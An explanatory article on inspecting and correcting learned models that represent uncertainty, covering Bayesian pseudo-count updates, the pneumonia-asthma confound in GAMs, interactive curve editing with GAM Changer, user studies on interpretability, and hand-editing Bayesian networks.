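# Can Learned Models That Represent Their Uncertainty Be Inspected and Corrected?

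## What does it mean for a learned model to state its uncertainty, and to be corrected?

A learned model gets its numbers or structure from an algorithm that fits them to data, rather than from a person. In supervised learning, the most common method, the algorithm receives many inputs paired with their correct outputs and produces a function that maps new inputs to outputs. That function can reflect patterns that occur in the data only by accident. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article on what people mean when they call a model understandable, gives the example of an image classifier trained on images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still do well on test images from the same collection. Anyone who wants to use it elsewhere has to find and correct that mistake.

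A person can correct a model by changing its parameters, its structure, its internal values or its training data. Parameters are the fitted numbers, such as the weight that a formula gives to each input. Structure is the form of the model, such as which variables depend on which. Internal values are the quantities that the model computes between a particular input and its output, and replacing one changes that single answer but not the model. Someone can also change the training data, for example by adding pictures of oranges and pumpkins, and fit the model again. A manual edit is a change that a person makes directly to parameters, structure or internal values. An automatic update is a change that an algorithm computes from new data or from a stated correction. Refitting on the extra pictures is an automatic update, even though a person chose the pictures.

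Some learned models also represent uncertainty explicitly, as a probability distribution within the model that a person can read and change. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018) argued in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* that a system that advises people should report how uncertain its inference is and where the uncertainty comes from, so that they can decide whether to act on its advice or look for more information. Explicit uncertainty could also help with correction. Because a distribution can record how much evidence supports a prediction as well as the prediction itself, a person could use it to see which numbers have little support, and an algorithm could use it to calculate how far new data should move them.

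### Ignorance and randomness

Evidence can reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each meaning a 50% probability, the same as for each side of the coin. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word but not the outcome of the toss. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and further information could remove it. The uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness that would remain however much anyone learned.

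Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends partly on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap when a model uses only one feature of each object, so some predictions in the overlap stay uncertain however much data is collected. Adding a second feature separates the classes and can remove that uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers but never observes directly: a model that tracks more of them can explain what a simpler model treats as noise. Changing a model's structure can therefore sometimes remove an error that refitting cannot.

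Whether more data reduces uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. All the training data come from one location, X = 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label at another location, X = 1, which the model must predict. Knowing the bit would remove all uncertainty about that label, but the data at X = 0 carry no information about the bit. One full bit of uncertainty therefore remains however many samples are collected there, while a single label from X = 1 removes all of it. In a milder, noisy version, a small share of the samples does fall at X = 1. The uncertainty then shrinks, but n samples barely reduce it unless that share is at least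 about 1/n. An automatic update can thus run for a long time on plentiful data without reducing the relevant uncertainty.

### Where the distribution sits

Kaplan and colleagues work through a planning problem with several distributions, in which a peacekeeping force must choose a route through a city. A route's safety depends on the mood of local groups. Nobody can observe this mood directly, but it affects attendance at civic centres and the level of violence that a camera picks up in a market. A Bayesian network connects these quantities. It is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every setting of the variables it depends on.

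The chance that a given route is safe is a distribution over outcomes. The network also has a distribution over the mood of the groups, which is a latent variable. Because the force has very little historical data, the entries in the tables are uncertain too, so Kaplan and colleagues give each entry a distribution over its possible values, which is a distribution over parameters. One could also assign probabilities to rival graphs, some with an arrow between mood and attendance and some without. This would be a distribution over hypotheses about how the city works. An analyst who learns that attendance fell because of a public holiday would want to change a different part of the model from one who learns that the camera is faulty, and keeping the distributions separate lets each analyst change the relevant part.

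Most classifiers offer much less, only a score attached to the output. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs that an image network called EfficientNet misclassified with high confidence, one as "typewriter keyboard" (83%) and the other as "stone wall" (88%). Such scores form a distribution over outcomes, and they may be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of predictions with a score of 80% turn out to be correct. But they contain no record of how much evidence produced them. Overwriting the 83% changes that one answer without changing the parameters that produced it.

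Kaplan and colleagues describe neural networks with a modified last layer that outputs a count of evidence for each class, so that an unfamiliar input should yield counts near zero. The network computes these counts afresh for each input, so nobody can edit them in storage as they could edit a table. Another common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Young proved that this can fail badly under two idealised kinds of training. If training drives every network to the same best predictor, their disagreement falls to zero even though the real uncertainty does not change. If the networks instead fit a fixed data set exactly, their disagreement depends on the scale of the random numbers from which training started, so the estimate can mostly reflect the training procedure.

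### Bayes' rule, and two models that both predict 50%

When a model does hold a distribution over hypotheses, probability theory prescribes how evidence should change it. For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes' rule is

p(h | D) = p(h) × p(D | h) / p(D)

The prior, p(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, p(h | D), is the product of the two divided by the overall probability of the data, p(D). It becomes the prior when more data arrive.

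If a machine succeeds or fails at each trial with an unknown success rate θ, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, which weights each θ in proportion to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). The numbers a and b act as pseudo-counts, so the model behaves as though it had already recorded a successes and b failures, and it predicts success with probability a/(a+b). After s successes and f failures, the likelihood is θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution with counts a+s and b+f.

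Now compare a model with pseudo-counts (1, 1) and a model with (100, 100) over eight trials, all of them successes.

| | Counts (1, 1) | Counts (100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the trials | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of θ before | 0.29 | 0.035 |
| Counts after eight successes | (9, 1) | (108, 100) |
| Prediction after | 90% | 51.9% |

The new prediction is a weighted average of the old one and the observed success rate, which is 100% here. The eight trials get 8/10 of the weight in the first model and 8/208 in the second. The second model would need 800 successes in a row to reach 90%.

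Before the trials, nobody could have told the models apart by their predictions. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a learner for whom every bias of a coin is equally likely and a learner certain that the coin is fair both predict heads with probability 1/2, because averaging over the hypotheses discards the difference. Philosophers distinguish the balance of evidence, or how far it favours one side, from its weight, or how much of it there is; both terms appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). A credence, the probability that a person or model gives to a claim, is resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. According to the EA Forum's entry *credal resilience*, new information is usually worth more where resilience is low, because it is more likely to change the credence.

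Researchers disagree about how to reduce this difference to one number. The standard measure is how much, on average, learning θ would reduce the uncertainty about the next outcome. It is 0.28 bits for the (1, 1) model and 0.004 bits for the (100, 100) model, out of a total of one bit in each case, which fits the intuition. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a case where intuitions differ, in which a learner has narrowed θ down to exactly two values, 0 and 1. The standard measure is at its maximum because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely about the next outcome. But under definitions based on how many hypotheses are left, epistemic uncertainty is close to zero because the learner has excluded every other value. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, across many methods, had rank correlations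 between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information. An editor can therefore rely more on the distribution itself, or on the counts, than on a single score for either kind of uncertainty.

Neither response in the table is a mistake in itself. If the counts of (100, 100) come from 200 real trials, eight more should barely matter. If an engineer has since replaced the machine, the old counts get in the way, and the rule can't discount them because the model has no hypothesis in which the success rate changes. The model is then misspecified, meaning that no hypothesis it can express matches the process that produced the data.

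Counts also complicate manual edits, because an engineer has to choose both the rate and how much evidence it should represent. Suppose the engineer knows that the true rate is about 90%. Counts of (9, 1) and (180, 20) both make the model predict 90%, but after eight failures in a row the first prediction falls to 50% and the second only to 87%.

### Reading a model, predicting it and finding its mistakes

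All of this assumes that a person can see what is wrong with the counts by looking at them. "Interpretable" can mean several things, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separates decomposability, where each part of a model has a plain meaning, from simulatability, where a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A long list of rules may be decomposable without being simulatable. Even a part with a plain meaning can mislead. In the paper's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

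An experiment suggests that seeing a model's parts does not guarantee that people will find its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The formula had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only the price it predicted. The two formulas predicted the same prices for nearly all the apartments. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-input formula were best at guessing what it would predict. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and so priced it far too high. Participants who could see the weights, including the one for bathrooms,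 corrected the price less than participants who could not.

A second experiment with 750 new participants produced the same result. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when participants were given a note that the apartment was unusual, which fits the researchers' explanation that the visible weights overloaded people's attention. The participants were laypeople, and the formula gave a single price with no measure of uncertainty. The experiments did not test whether showing a wide range around the unusual apartment's price would have had the same effect as the note.

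### Four tests of a correction

After someone changes a model to fix a mistake, they need to check whether the change worked. The most developed tests for this come from research on editing facts in neural networks, and they apply to any learned model with small adjustments.

1. The correction takes effect. The model gives the new answer to the question that prompted the edit, and to the same question in other words. *SAKE* (2025), a paper on editing models that process sound, calls the two parts reliability and generality.
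2. Its consequences follow. Answers that depend on the corrected fact change with it, a property known as portability.
3. Unrelated behaviour stays the same. Researchers call this locality, and a failure of it is a side effect.
4. It survives later updates. *DSCA* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text, tests a model after a series of edits on every edit made up to that point, and so catches early corrections that later ones have undone.

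The second and third tests can use closely related questions. In one example from *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), a question about what type of music the drummer Hamid Drake plays tests locality, and a question about the country where that genre originated tests portability. An edit to the genre's country of origin should change the second answer but not the first. Someone has to decide in advance which answers should change and which should stay the same, and the scores depend on that decision.

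*SAKE* points out that locality measures whether old behaviour persists, not whether it was right. An edit that happened to fix a second, unrelated error would therefore get a lower locality score.

For models with explicit uncertainty, the third test has to compare the distributions, or at least how the original and edited models respond to the same new data. If an editor resets the counts of (100, 100) to (1, 1), the prediction stays at 50%, so a test that compares only predictions finds no side effect. But after eight successes, the edited model predicts 90%, while the original would have predicted 52%.

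The fourth test needs a similar adjustment, because a model that learns ought to give up a correction when enough good evidence goes against it. Eight failures undid the engineer's correction, which had set the counts to (9, 1). The update was right if the failures were genuine, but it destroyed a sound correction if they came from a broken sensor, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

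## Are simpler models easier to inspect and correct?

An engineer who looks at two pseudo-counts can see the whole model. The argument for simpler models is that people can still inspect them in a similar way when there are more inputs. If a model has few parts, a person can check all of them. If each part also affects the output independently of the others, a person can predict what a change will do. A large neural network has neither property, because each answer depends on many weights and each weight affects many answers.

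A model that is easy to inspect is not always easy to correct. A short decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, has few parts, but changing the first question can alter many answers because it sends cases down different branches. A model with fifty independent parts takes longer to read, but a person can change any one part without affecting the others.

### One curve for each input

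A generalised additive model, or GAM, has independent parts. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each x is an input, such as a patient's age, and each f is a curve that turns that input into a score. The constant β₀ sets the overall level, and E[y] is the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[y] is a probability p, and g converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Each curve averages zero over the training data, so a score of zero means that the input neither raises nor lowers the prediction compared with the average patient.

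Suppose an editor adds an adjustment d to the curve for age. Subtracting the old formula from the new one cancels every term except d(age). The score therefore changes by the same amount for all patients of a given age, and patients at ages where d is zero keep their old predictions. The editor knows before making the change whose predictions it could alter unintentionally. The change in probability, however, depends on the patient's original risk. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 10% risk to about 15% and a 50% risk to about 62%.

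Logistic regression is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. Having fewer parameters makes it harder to edit locally, because changing the slope for age changes the score at every age. Modern GAMs usually divide an input into many narrow bins with a score for each, so an editor can change the score for 86-year-olds without changing it for 40-year-olds. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of inputs, viewable as heat maps. To remove the whole effect of age from these models, an editor has to change both the age curve and the heat maps that involve age.

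### The asthma curve

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known case for editable models, which comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression.

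The reason was a rule found by a less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules. According to the rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors considered these patients very high-risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) noted in a talk. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have turned away patients like those who had survived because of intensive care.

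The researchers knew how to remove this error from the neural network, for example by dropping the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they rejected the network because they could not see what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but in a single weight that someone could set to zero or make positive.

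Caruana and colleagues later trained a GAM on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, with a term for each of 46 inputs and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma pattern appeared again, and they suggest either deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but wanted it investigated before anyone edited those terms. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract about the same work, the 1990s system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed these problems until the GAM displayed them. The system's rules were easy to read but covered too little of the data to reveal the data's other faults.

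Whether the asthma curve needs correcting depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model suits a health insurer forecasting deaths under the care that patients actually receive. Using the same model to help decide what care they receive is dangerous.

### Redrawing curves with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that displays a GAM's curves in a web browser. A user can select a stretch of a curve and drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it to the value at either end, or set it to zero. The user can also force it to rise or fall steadily, which the tool does with isotonic regression. This method finds the steadily rising or falling curve closest to the original, giving more weight to bins that contain more data.

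After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for all the sample patients, for those in the selected stretch, or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows how the affected patients differ from everyone else on the other inputs. A history panel stores every edit with a note of the reason, and the user can reverse any edit.

Two physicians on the research team used GAM Changer on medical models. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped so sharply after age 100 that centenarians had about the same score as people 30 years younger. The team had no good evidence that centenarians were safer, so it levelled the curve. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 sample patients, disproportionately women, and made the model wrongly classify two survivors as deaths. This lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, so the change was far easier to see among those 28 patients than in the full sample. The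 team also set the asthma score to zero, which it called conservative because the true risk for asthmatic patients may be above average.

The second model used data from 26,564 patients to estimate which children needed treatment for sepsis. One of its curves showed the risk at different breathing rates. The physician made the upper part of this curve rise steadily but decided against a straight line, which would have removed a plateau at moderately raised rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who do not need sepsis treatment. Many very low blood pressure readings are errors, but the physician raised the score for them anyway, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing a sick child.

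Accuracy on the available data can't show whether such edits are right. The test patients received the same treatment as those in the training data, so a model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk will tend to be more accurate on them than a corrected one. Wang and colleagues consider accuracy a secondary measure for this reason, and they planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

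They also tested the tool with seven data scientists, recruited through the online issue board of a GAM software library. After an eight-minute tutorial, each edited a model that predicted whether people would repay loans. The participants rated the tool an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment.

The participants disagreed about what to correct. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five participants thought this made sense because such people have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway. One wanted a steady relationship between debt and score, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third left the pattern alone, and a fourth would have consulted finance experts first. All of them could read the curve, but it did not show them whether the pattern was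 wrong.

All seven participants were volunteers who already built GAMs for work, and a list of suggested tasks specified which curves to edit. There was no comparison group. The study therefore can't show how often people would find an error without a hint, or whether their edits improved the model. The unanimous top score for enjoyment is also weak evidence, because even if the seven had been a random sample, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with only about 65% of users giving that score.

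### Error bands and misleading data

GAMs can also show where a curve is based on little data. Caruana and colleagues fitted their model to 100 random resamples of the training patients and drew error bars one standard deviation above and below each curve. The bars are longer where there are few patients, because the resamples differ more there. In the pneumonia model used in *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), the width of the band around the age curve was closely related to the number of patients at each age. Someone editing the model can use the bars to avoid reading too much into a bump. For example, the risk of death seemed to rise steeply for patients with more than six other diseases, but a roughly flat line between three and eight also fit within the bars.

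The bars measure how much the curve would change with a different sample from the same source, so they help an editor find errors caused by too little data. They do not reveal errors caused by a misleading source, such as the asthma one. Asthmatic patients received intensive care in every resample, and more patients from the same hospitals would have narrowed the bars around the wrong value. Once a physician redraws part of a curve, the old bars no longer apply to that part, because the new value comes from the physician's judgement and the model does not record how confident the physician was.

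### How a deleted effect returns

An edit to one curve leaves the others unchanged only until someone refits the model. Suppose a simple score has a weight of −0.5 for asthma and +0.1 for wheezing, and that 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. If an editor removes the asthma input and refits the model by least squares, the new weight for wheezing is

0.1 + (−0.5) × (0.60 − 0.05) = −0.175

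Wheezing now appears to protect patients, because it partly stands in for asthma. The same happens if the editor fixes the asthma weight at zero and refits everything else. If the editor refits the model with no restrictions, the original asthma weight returns. The numbers are invented and the formula is exact only for least squares, but other ways of fitting a GAM can also shift effects between correlated inputs.

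Caruana advises keeping suspect inputs in the model during training, letting it learn the unwanted pattern, and editing the term afterwards. In the example, deleting the asthma weight after training leaves wheezing at +0.1. His slides give no measurements of how well this works. When two inputs nearly always occur together, the data can't show which one the effect should be assigned to, so the curve that the editor keeps may already include part of it. Someone also has to repeat the deletion after every refit, which is one use for a stored history of edits.

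### Do people notice the mistakes?

The physicians were experts looking for faults. Experiments with laypeople have been less encouraging. The four apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants in total. Seeing a short formula's weights helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting a large mistake. In the first experiment, the researchers also measured how closely people followed the formula on ten ordinary apartments, where copying it would have improved their estimates on average. People who saw the weights of the two-input formula followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input one.

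A control group that had no model did worse than the other groups on the ordinary apartments, but it did best on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who could see the model's weights did worst on that apartment.

The third experiment asked 1,000 new participants to estimate every price before they saw the model. Visible weights then made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. Anchoring might explain the earlier results. Participants had first guessed what the model would predict, and those who guessed its inflated price accurately may have stayed close to that number. The fourth experiment, which tested the warning note on 800 participants, didn't ask for these guesses. Visible weights still hampered people who got no note, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation.

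These participants were correcting single predictions, not looking for faults in the formula. The weights were useful for finding faults, since the researchers designed the unusual apartments after noticing how much the formula added for each bathroom. A hospital could have experts inspect a model's curves before use and still hide the curves from the doctors who see its predictions, at least until the doctors ask. None of the four experiments tested whether people who inspect a model in advance find more of its errors when they can see its parts.

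### Explanations that people can rewrite

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a model better when they can change it. Its system, CoExplain, displays a neural network's behaviour as a small decision tree and can convert rules a person writes into an equivalent network. The 43 participants came from a university and worked on three prediction tasks. One group could only read the tree, a second could rewrite it, and a third could also ask the software to adjust the cut-off values or rearrange the tree. The researchers trained the network on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule learned from another part, so that the network and the rule would conflict.

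| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with software help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs predicted correctly: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Model outputs predicted correctly: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Model outputs predicted correctly: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
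| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

People who could edit were much better at predicting the model's output, but they had partly written its rules, so this does not show that they understood the original network better than the readers did. Editing by hand also lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 19 percentage points. That loss is serious if the model will still be used on such data, but acceptable if the guideline describes the cases it will be used on. The gain on the guideline's data is less certain, because the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant and participants had the guideline rule as a starting point.

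In an earlier study with 14 people, Chen and colleagues found that participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. Participants often knew which inputs should matter but struggled to choose cut-off values, such as the blood pressure at which a patient counts as high-risk. Software can estimate those values from data while the person decides on the structure of the rules.

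Chen and colleagues also compared editing with an automatic update on the heart disease task. The network needed 148 newly labelled patients to match the guideline as well as CoExplain's users did. They estimated that a person would take about 16 minutes to label that many. The task favoured editing because the labels came from a guideline rule short enough for a person to write down, whereas many corrections are easier to give as examples than as a rule.

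### When a simple model is accurate enough

Choosing a simple model for its readability may reduce accuracy, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the loss is small or zero for most tabular data with noisy outcomes. Tabular data are tables of separate measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and outcomes are noisy when identical inputs can lead to different results.

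Her argument uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. It contains every model f with L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where L(f) is the error of f, L* is the lowest error in the class of models under consideration, and ε is a small tolerance. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that this set must contain simple models if it is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar functions and if simple functions can closely approximate complex ones. Each neighbourhood then contains at least one simple function that is nearly as accurate as the best model.

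Noise tends to make the set of good models larger. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes this to the analyst's choices. Noise makes complex models overfit, so the analyst restricts the search to simpler ones, and good models then make up a larger share of those that remain. The paper proves part of this argument for particular kinds of model, and the rest describes how analysts usually behave.

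Caruana and colleagues' results fit Rudin's claim. Their second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for both tasks.

| | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

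The GAM with pairs matched or beat the two complex methods, which combine many decision trees. Logistic regression did worse on both tasks, and Rudin accepts that straight lines are often too simple. She defines a simple model as one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she includes GAMs. But the readmission data had thousands of inputs, and a GAM with a curve for each is far too long for anyone to check in full, though an editor could still change each curve separately.

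A large Rashomon set, meaning many models that are about equally accurate, helps correction because an editor who dislikes one model can look for another that is just as accurate and has more sensible parts. Rudin reports that software can now list all the good small decision trees for a data set. But a large set also hinders correction, because when equally accurate models give an input different effects, the shape of one model's curve for that input is weak evidence about the world. Rudin's group therefore calculates an input's importance across many good models and many resamples of the data, and reports a distribution instead of a single value.

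Even when data are noisy, a simple model can be accurate only if simple functions can approximate the pattern. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two switches is on. Caruana's slides use this type of rule to show what a sum of separate effects (an additive model) can't represent. The best additive model gets three of the four switch settings right. If all four are equally common and noise reverses 10% of the outcomes, the best possible model is right 90% of the time and the best additive model only 70%. Adding a term for the pair of switches solves this case, but pair terms would also fail on a rule that depends on many inputs at once.

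Rudin excludes images and language from her claim. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so there is little noise to enlarge the set of good models, and very complex neural networks dominate both fields. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites the handwritten digits of MNIST, on which almost any method does well, to show that a lack of noise does not always rule out simple models. Even if a GAM classified images accurately, its curves would show the effect of each pixel's brightness, and a person would have no reason to prefer one shape to another. Editing becomes practical only if an earlier step turns the raw data into named measurements, as Chen and colleagues did in a small demonstration with heart traces.

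## How is a probabilistic model edited by hand?

Like a GAM, a Bayesian network can be edited one part at a time, by changing the table of probabilities for a variable that people have named. Editing one table leaves the others unchanged, but it can alter the network's conclusions about variables several arrows away, so its effects are harder to predict than those of redrawing one of a GAM's curves.

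### Local tables

*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) uses a small network about a building. Fire causes smoke, and either fire or tampering can set off the alarm. The alarm makes people leave, which leads to a report of an evacuation. Each variable is true or false, and its table has one row for each setting of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The alarm's table has four rows, which give the probability that it sounds as 99% if there is only a fire, 85% if there is only tampering, 50% if there are both and 0.01% if there is neither. Fire and tampering have no parents, so each has a single prior, 1% for fire and 2% for tampering.

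To find the probability of any complete state of the building, the network multiplies one entry from each table:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Without this factorisation, six true-or-false variables would need 63 separate numbers. The tables need only 12, and each is a probability that someone familiar with buildings could try to estimate, such as the chance that people leave when no alarm has sounded.

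### Lasting edits

The smallest edit changes one entry in a row of probabilities. The row must sum to one, so the other entries have to change too, and the usual method keeps the ratios between them. If an editor raises the first entry of the row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to 0.8, the others become 0.15 and 0.05.

Overwriting an entry discards the data behind it, whereas adding pseudo-counts to the row combines the data with the editor's opinion. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, give the formula

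pᵢ = (α × qᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + c₁ + … + cₘ)

Here cᵢ is the number of times value i occurred in the data for that row, qᵢ is the editor's probability for it, and α is the number of imaginary cases the editor's opinion counts as. Suppose 18 of 200 healthy people tested positive for a disease, a rate of 9%, and the editor believes the true rate is 2%. If the editor's opinion counts as 100 cases, the new entry is (100 × 0.02 + 18)/300, or 6.7%.

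An editor can also add or remove arrows, as long as the arrows never form a loop. Giving a variable a true-or-false parent doubles the rows in its table. If the editor copies the old rows into the new ones, the network's predictions stay the same until someone changes a row. Removing an arrow merges rows. Without the arrow from tampering to the alarm, the alarm's table needs only one probability for fire and one for no fire. Averaging the old rows, with weights of 2% for tampering and 98% for none, gives 98.0% with a fire and 1.7% without. The alarm then goes off as often as before, but hearing it no longer raises the probability of tampering.

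Adding a variable can correct a mistake that isn't in any table entry. D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty*, gives an example from early news of the Chernobyl accident. One report of thousands of deaths produces a belief of 0.7 in the claim. A second report, treated as independent, raises the belief to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Both reports then turn out to come from the same unconfirmed telephone interview. Once the model includes this shared source, the belief returns to 0.7. D'Ambrosio's program stored the independence assumption separately, so it could withdraw the assumption without rebuilding the model.

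### Evidence about a single case

These edits affect every later use of the network. Conditioning on evidence changes only the conclusions about the case at hand. Take a disease that 1% of people have, and a test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 9% of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a positive result has the disease with probability

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 = 9.2%

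The tables stay the same, so the next patient starts at 1% again.

Sometimes the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a nurse reads a test strip in poor light and reports "80% positive". Under Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, 80% is the probability that the result is positive once everything is taken into account. The probability of disease is then 0.8 × 9.2% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 7.4%, where 9.2% and 0.1% are the probabilities of disease after a positive and a negative result.

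Judea Pearl's method, virtual evidence, treats the report as a likelihood. What the nurse saw is four times as probable if the strip is positive as if it is negative. This evidence raises the network's probability of a positive result from 9.8% to 30%, and the probability of disease to 2.9%. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes one of the two methods as working from the evidence to the variable and the other from the variable to the evidence. Its experiments showed that misinterpreting uncertain evidence can change the results greatly.

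Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules differ most clearly when the nurse can't tell whether the strip is positive and says "50%". *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) shows that evidence that is equally likely either way has no effect under Pearl's rule, so the chance of disease stays at 1%. Jeffrey's rule sets the chance of a positive strip to 50%, which raises the chance of disease to 4.6%. Anyone entering such a report therefore has to know whether the nurse had already allowed for how rare positive results are.

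The rules also differ when a second nurse gives the same report. Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of a positive strip to 80% again, which changes nothing. Pearl's rule multiplies the two ratios to get 16 to 1 and raises the probability of disease to 5.9%, which is right only if the nurses' errors are independent. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) traces the difference between the rules to this assumption.

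A causal intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. If someone forges a positive result, the result is no longer evidence about the patient, and the probability of disease stays at 1%. The calculation removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the network in place. *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care* applies this method to the choice of treatment. Suppose half of all patients are fit, and 80% of fit patients and 20% of unfit patients have surgery. One-year survival after surgery is 90% for fit patients and 50% for unfit patients. Among patients who had surgery, 82% survive, because most of them were fit. If doctors operated on everyone, 70% would survive, and this is the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to operate on all such patients.

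| | Probability of disease for this patient | Tables for the next patient |
|---|---|---|
| No test result | 1% | Same |
| Positive result | 9.2% | Same |
| "80% positive", Jeffrey's rule | 7.4% | Same |
| "80% positive", Pearl's rule | 2.9% | Same |
| Forged positive result | 1% | Same |
| Positive result, after an editor lowers the false-positive rate to 2.1% | 30% | Changed |

### Working backwards from a rejected conclusion

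Experts often object to a network's conclusion without knowing which entry caused it. Sensitivity analysis, as Chan and Darwiche describe it, finds every entry that could repair the conclusion on its own and calculates how much it would have to change. The probability of any set of observations is a straight-line function of each entry, provided the rest of its row adjusts in proportion. A conclusion such as "the probability of fire, given smoke" is one such probability divided by another. Setting this ratio to the expert's value gives an equation that is easy to solve for the entry. If the solution is not between 0 and 1, that entry can't repair the conclusion alone. Chan and Darwiche's program, SamIam, checks all the entries with about as much computation as three ordinary calculations with the network.

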